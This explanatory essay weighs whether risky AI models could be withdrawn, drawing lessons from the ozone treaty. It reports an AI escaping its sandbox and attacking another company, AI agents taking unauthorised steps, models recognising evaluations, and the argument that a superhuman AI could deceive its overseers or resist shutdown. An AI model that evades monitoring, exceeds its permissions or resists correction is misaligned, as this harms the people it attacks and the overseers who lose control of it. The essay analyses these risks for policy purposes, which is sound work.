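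Narrow tools can match or beat general models at the tasks the tools were built for. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and has a public database of more than 200 million structures. GraphCast, a weather model also from DeepMind, beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures in a 2023 study. Neither could replace a chatbot, but a laboratory that used a general model only to predict protein shapes would lose little by switching to AlphaFold.

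A narrow tool can still be harmful. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they changed drug-design software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and producing such a substance is much harder than designing it.

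Of the possible substitutes, companies plan least for human work. People who used GPT-4o for emotional support could in principle have turned to a therapist or a friend, but many had chosen it because it was always available. One man told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of suicide. Lawyers for other users blame it for deaths. A withdrawal could therefore help some people and hurt others, and comparing two models' average scores would not show who was in which group.

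### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of replacement in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They describe an AI agent as having intelligence, goals and the means to act in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and very limited means to act. It would explain observations and answer questions.

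The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers a question by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Averaging keeps the system from becoming overconfident. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and the user asks whether an action would cause serious harm. One theory puts the chance at 0.1% and the other at 20%. A system that picked one theory might answer 0.1%, but the average is about 10%.

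Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. A 1% limit would block the action in this example. Companies could keep their agents, which makes the proposal easier to adopt than a ban.

A guardrail also has to avoid blocking too many harmless actions. If a task takes an agent 200 steps and the guardrail wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless steps, only about 37% of harmless tasks will finish without interruption. Fable 5's classifiers already do a simpler version of this job, because they recognise types of dangerous request, whereas a Scientist AI would have to predict what an action would lead to. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless.

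The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and reports no tests of a finished system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that June to develop the idea, with about $30 million. None of the users in the cases above could have switched to a Scientist AI, and Fable 5's classifier results provide little evidence of how well one would work.

Critics doubt that a system built only to answer questions would stay that way. A user could ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, turning the system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger, so their design also depends on controlling who can use the system and how. Another worry is that training only approximates the ideal calculation, and could produce a system that states wrong probabilities or has learned unintended goals.

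### Tool AI

The idea of building tools instead of agents dates back to at least 2019. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, published that year, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that very advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own long-term goals. Companies could combine many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking another service's work. They could even automate the development of new services this way.

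Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, turned a similar idea into a policy proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is highly capable and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow. Aguirre would allow powerful tools that lack the full combination but prevent developers from building systems with all three. He proposes limits on computing power for training and running models, and strict legal liability that grows as a system combines more of the three properties.

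The writer Gwern Branwen had already set out the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent can act faster because it doesn't wait for a person to approve every step, and it can learn more by choosing its own experiments. Customers would therefore pay more for agents, and companies that sold only tools would fall behind. OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra fit this prediction, since the company designed the model to complete long tasks with little human help. But the model's failures explain why a customer might prefer a tool for work in which an unauthorised step would do harm.

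The boundary is also hard to enforce. A general model that only answers questions becomes more autonomous when a developer connects it to a browser, a payment system and a program that keeps prompting it. Aguirre's limits on computing power would cover the largest models, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A rule based on what a system can do would be more precise, though it would need frequent testing.

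### Who can order a withdrawal?

A company can normally withdraw its own model whenever its contracts allow. The US government restricted Fable 5 through export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of these controls. The Commerce Department dropped the restriction after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

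The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 took effect immediately. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a law with clear and transparent procedures. It warned that if the government held every company to the same standard and recalled models over such narrow flaws, nearly all new releases would stop.

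The European Union has such a law. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The process can have several steps:

1. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a possible risk across the EU.
2. The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself or through outside experts.
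3. It can discuss remedies with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.
4. It can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or take the model off the market.
5. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If a model's training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. No order to withdraw a model under Article 93 is publicly known. The power to order a withdrawal covers only the EU market, so it would not have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never put on sale. It also cannot erase copies of a downloadable model from users' computers.

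In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. It restored access after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools that disguise a user's location increased. Some users probably kept using ChatGPT through another country instead of switching to a substitute.

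## Do these cases show that risky AI systems could be withdrawn?

The history of CFCs and leaded gasoline supports withdrawing particular AI models when a replacement keeps most of what people use them for. It gives much less support for abandoning a whole class of AI whose value and danger come from the same ability. Governments have no measure of AI risk comparable to ODP or GWP, and users who lose one model can often download another that nobody can recall. Researchers also disagree about whether there would be time to fix mistakes. Governments took 29 years after the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs, but some researchers think a superhuman AI that went wrong would leave nobody able to correct anything.

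### The argument from imperfect substitutes

Countries gave up CFCs and leaded gasoline, which people around the world used every day, without waiting for harmless replacements, and dealt with many of the replacements' faults later. By the same reasoning, a developer or government that finds an AI model too dangerous needs only a tolerable replacement to withdraw it, and can deal with the replacement's faults later.

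The order of events strengthens the argument, because companies developed most CFC substitutes after restrictions began to look likely. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who studied the ozone hole in Antarctica, calls the belief that producers already had substitutes ready an "urban myth" in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The hosts also retell a story about the Clean Air Act of 1970 from her book. Car makers told Congress that they could not cut emissions by 90%, but a General Motors engineer privately told a committee aide that they would build a clean car if the law required one. Part of the reason that today's most capable AI has no safe substitute may similarly be that nobody is required to build one.

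Regulation worked this way because chemists already knew of possible substitute molecules and engineers knew that catalysts could clean exhaust gases. The closest equivalents for highly capable AI are research plans such as Scientist AI. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

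Users do not always give up a dangerous product, even when substitutes exist. Farmers used methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that also destroys ozone, to sterilise soil. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol*, an essay on why the treaty is hard to copy, describes how American farmers won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". The exemptions delayed the phase-out by several years, although research had indicated that the gas was fairly easy to replace. Businesses that have built their work around an AI model could ask for similar exemptions. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested, and after a day the company promised to restore it to paying users.

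### Who compares AI with ozone?

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who host the podcast and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, see both problems as races in which no company or country wants to stop alone. They think the Montreal Protocol shows that governments can end such a race. The center's newsletter about the episode, *From Ozone to AI*, argues that people are wrong to treat the course of AI as inevitable.

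The comparison sometimes relies on a simplified history. According to the web page for the Center for Humane Technology's episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), 198 nations signed the Montreal Protocol two years after the ozone hole was discovered. In the episode itself, Solomon said that about 25 countries joined at first and the others followed over many years. The treaty therefore did not need universal agreement to begin.

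*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed that a single international body should develop the most advanced AI while member countries banned such work elsewhere. It cited the move from CFCs to "the safer HFC technology" as a precedent. HFCs are safer for the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so that move led to a second round of regulation, with governments agreeing in 2016 to limit HFCs too.

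Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and only after scientists had measured a large loss of ozone. *Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay on climate lessons for AI safety, nevertheless treats the treaty as proof that early precaution can work when nobody can forecast the outcome.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to scientific agreement about the danger, identifiable alternatives, and money for countries that would otherwise lose out. It suggests that similar payments could be useful for AI, but notes that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisation and has more immediate effects on competition. Researchers also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of ozone depletion by the late 1980s.

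Solomon saw "a big difference" when Harris drew the parallel, though she said she was not an AI expert. American consumers had already turned away from spray cans, and CFC producers could make money from something else. AI companies expect enormous profits from the technology itself, so she thinks change would need much more public pressure. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol* makes a similar point about climate change. CFC makers had many other products, while oil companies would have little to sell without oil.

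The force of this objection depends on what a company has to withdraw. A developer that withdraws one model can sell another, as DuPont sold HFCs in place of CFCs. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If governments banned all highly capable general-purpose models, companies that sell little else would be closer to the oil company's position.

*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) questions whether ozone is a good model for climate policy. The paper disputes the assumptions that science drives policy and that governments act when scientists issue a single international assessment. If the paper is right, an expert panel on AI risk could inform a decision to withdraw a model but would not be enough to cause one.

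### Can an AI system keep its uses without its dangers?

Chemists could keep the cooling and avoid the ozone damage by removing chlorine from refrigerants. But the resulting HFCs still trapped heat, so the change did not at first stop refrigerants from contributing to warming. AI also has to be judged one use and one risk at a time.

| What people want | Danger | How far the two separate |
|---|---|---|
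| Writing, tutoring and everyday advice | Flattery and unsafe advice | Mostly, through better training |
| Answers about general science | Help with biological weapons | Partly, by removing specialised knowledge |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Attacks that use the same flaws | Hardly at all within the model |
| Long tasks without supervision | Actions beyond the user's permission | Partly, by limiting access and asking for approval |
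| Research beyond human understanding | Loss of control | Unknown |

Flattery is the easiest to separate from a model's usefulness, because a model can help users write a letter without flattering them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, and users kept nearly all its abilities. But some people value the warmth itself, and a safer manner can make the product worse for them.

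Developers can sometimes leave dangerous knowledge out of an AI model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained small language models after removing text about biological threats from the training data. The models did no worse on unrelated tests, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The method also works less well for virologists, because their legitimate work needs some of the removed knowledge.

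Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers both need to find the same flaws. Anthropic controlled who could use this ability by reserving Mythos 5 for trusted partners and putting stricter filters on Fable 5. This is closer to restricting a chemical to licensed users than to replacing it.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra suggested that persistence creates a similar problem in AI agents. A developer can block the model's access to passwords, payments and the internet, or have a person approve each important step. These measures reduce the danger, but they also reduce the time the agent saves.

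For superintelligence, the ability itself may be the danger. OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November 2026 that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it was perfectly aligned, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, and said these could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improve. No substitute could offer the full ability without the risk they describe.

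One way to avoid this problem is to keep existing systems but stop building more capable ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to do this. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Users would lose future improvements but keep present services, so the treaty would disrupt daily life far less than a withdrawal. It would not remove risks from models already in use, including some that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity.

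### How can governments compare AI risks?

The Montreal Protocol sets limits in kilograms of gas multiplied by the gas's ozone depletion potential or global warming potential. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. One company's "high" risk may mean something different from another's.

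OpenAI has suggested a measure called perplexity as part of the answer, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. If it raises that probability to 20%, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity is better, and developers could compare models by running them on the same text and correcting for the different ways they divide it.

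Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and does not reflect its safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so their perplexity should be about the same, yet Anthropic considered only Fable 5 suitable for general release. Later training can also make a model better at coding or working alone without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests and making the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

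Computing power is another possible unit. World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes permits for computing, weighted by risk. Such a scheme would resemble CO₂-equivalent:

permits needed = computing used × risk weight

Governments could estimate the amount of computing from chips and electricity, but they would also need a defensible risk weight. A kilogram of HFC-134a has the same physical effect in 2026 as in 1990, whereas developers get more capability from the same amount of computing as methods improve, so the risk weight would need frequent changes. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) expects any AI standard to need revision within a year or two.

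Evaluations can compare models on one narrow risk. A laboratory can give two models the same simulated computer network and count how often each attacks a forbidden target, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. Judging overall danger is much harder when one model responds better to users in crisis but is more likely to attack forbidden targets. The Montreal Protocol has the same difficulty, since no physical law converts ozone depletion potential into global warming potential. Governments could set separate AI limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, without combining them into one total.

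A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), presented models with a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A low rate of bad behaviour in an evaluation may therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

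CFG's *AI Risk Thresholds*, policy advice from a European think tank, argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for more certainty. The Protocol partly supports this, because its GWPs are also uncertain and scientists have revised them. But the revisions never cast doubt on whether CFC-12 warms more per kilogram than HFC-134a. An AI threshold can tolerate similar errors if it still ranks the more dangerous model above the less dangerous one, but nobody has shown that current evaluations do so reliably across developers.

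### Would safer models be used more?

A replacement's total harm depends on how much people use it as well as how dangerous it is. HFC emissions rose because people used more cooling, and that use is still growing. The Indian Express reports that India's cooling demand will more than double by 2035 under current policies.

A similar calculation applies to AI:

expected harm = number of uses × average harm per use

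If a new model halves the average harm per use, total harm stays the same if use doubles and rises if use more than doubles. Use could easily grow that much, because schools and hospitals that rejected the old model could adopt a safer one, and because developers keep lowering prices, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Sol. Extra use also brings more benefits, so an increase in total harm does not by itself mean that releasing the new model was a mistake.

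For rare disasters, the important figure is the chance that at least one happens. If each task carries the same small risk p and the risks are independent, that chance over n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a one in ten million chance of causing a serious accident on each task and performs ten million tasks a year. The chance of at least one accident that year is about 63%. If a replacement halves the risk per task but performs ten times as many tasks, the chance rises above 99%. In practice, every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses, so the risks are not independent. An attacker who discovers a fault in one copy can exploit it in all of them.

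The Kigali Amendment deals with growth by limiting a country's total HFCs, measured in CO₂-equivalent, however many machines people buy. Most AI rules and company policies set standards for individual models, so they work more like a limit on the GWP of refrigerant in new equipment. Permits for computing could cap the total, but they would also limit harmless uses such as translation unless the permits were weighted by risk accurately enough to distinguish those uses from risky ones.

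### Would users turn to rivals?

A company that withdraws a model can lose customers to a less careful rival. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from increasingly capable models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, out of concern that stopping alone could leave less careful developers ahead.

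OpenAI cited a similar problem after it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, using the competitive disadvantage of pausing as an argument for common standards, A News reports. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. These companies have an interest in rules that also bind their rivals, much as DuPont did once it had invested in alternatives to CFCs. OpenAI's pause also shows that a company can sometimes act alone despite competition, at least for a few weeks.

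Open models, which anyone can download, make the problem worse. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model, scored 58. The index measures general ability, so the gap between these scores does not show how far apart the models are in dangerous skills, and it cannot be converted into months.

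Withdrawing a model is therefore most useful while no rival can do the same dangerous thing. Anthropic's tests suggested that the open model Kimi K2.7 could do the same dangerous thing as Fable 5. If open models are several months behind in some other dangerous skill, withdrawing the leading closed model could delay misuse by about that long. It could protect ordinary users for longer, since most of them will not set up a downloaded model.

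The Montreal Protocol dealt with rivals by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. *The Success and Failure of the Montreal Protocol* explains that these countries risked losing their supply of CFCs and their markets for products containing them, and that the pressure on them grew as more producers joined. The treaty also rewarded members through the Multilateral Fund, which Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) considers the most important part of the treaty's design.

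An AI treaty could also start with a few countries. According to the Korea Times article, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and limits the scale of training. A country outside the coalition could then find it hard to buy chips. Members could offer other countries access to approved models in return for joining, much as the Multilateral Fund pays for new factories.

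AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* explains why controls on physical materials may not work for AI. A trained model is software, so people can copy it indefinitely, and better methods can reduce the need for advanced chips. The article is about nuclear treaties, but the objection also applies to using the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for AI. A person who shares a model still has a copy, unlike a smuggler who sells a cylinder of CFC-12.

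Cheating would also be harder to detect with AI than with CFCs. *A 36-year-old treaty is slowing the Arctic meltdown* (Fickling, 2023) describes how scientists traced unexpected emissions of CFC-11 to eastern China in the 2010s, and the release stopped. Inspectors could look for large AI data centres by their electricity use and chip purchases, but they have no equivalent of an air sample to detect someone running a downloaded model on a few machines.

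An agreement that left out a major rival would probably lose political support. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* notes that the Kyoto Protocol did not require China to reduce its emissions, which caused a backlash in the United States. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time and money but still set deadlines for them. An AI agreement that exempted China would face the same problem as Kyoto, and giving China later deadlines would be a poor solution if a few months were enough for it to take the lead.

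### Would there be time to correct a mistake?

*Climate action whose time is here*, in The New Indian Express, describes the addition of HFCs as an example of the Montreal Protocol's "start and strengthen" approach. Solomon likewise told the podcast that a modest first agreement gives engineers and governments a way to keep working together. The approach depends on early mistakes being small enough to correct.

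Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI does not meet this condition. Developers cannot precisely choose an AI's goals or read them from its internal workings. They can test and correct it while people can still shut it down, but a method that works on a weaker system may fail once a system is capable enough to deceive or overpower the people in charge. After such a failure, nobody could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair once it has left.

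Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence reject gradual regulation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would stop research towards superintelligence. A note to the draft advises against smaller steps that only keep a later shutdown possible, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, also wants governments to act without waiting for another warning. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds that no foreseeable technical method would keep people in control of such systems.

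In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to succeed the first time a failure could be fatal, but disagreed that earlier failures teach them little about how to do so. Researchers can study deception in weaker models, test ways to catch it and use AI systems to check one another. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons may stop applying once a failure could be fatal.

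Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect more gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that businesses and governments take decades to adopt powerful technologies, which leaves time to find faults and adapt. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks than try to stop the spread of AI. Their argument is strongest for harms that grow with ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or faulty decisions in public services. It is weaker for a dangerous system inside a developer's laboratory, which could cause harm before any customer adopts it.

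The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a training environment and joined other AI agents in attacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Common Dreams, the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. People stopped the attack and learned from it, as the gradual view predicts. But OpenAI's monitoring did not stop it first, and withdrawing a public product would not have prevented an attack that began in training.

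Ozone loss was faster than scientists expected. Solomon recalls that in the 1970s they thought CFCs might reduce the ozone layer by about 5% over a century. A decade later they measured losses of around half over Antarctica, caused by reactions on polar clouds that they had not foreseen. The damage was reversible, because chlorine slowly leaves the stratosphere once people stop releasing CFCs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to resist attempts to stop it, which would make a similar surprise much more dangerous.

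Solomon suggested judging a technology by how hard it is to undo a mistake. A chatbot that runs only on its developer's computers is relatively easy to withdraw, but a downloadable model is much harder to withdraw. If a system could prevent its own shutdown, evidence from its use would come too late, so developers would have to judge the risk before building it.
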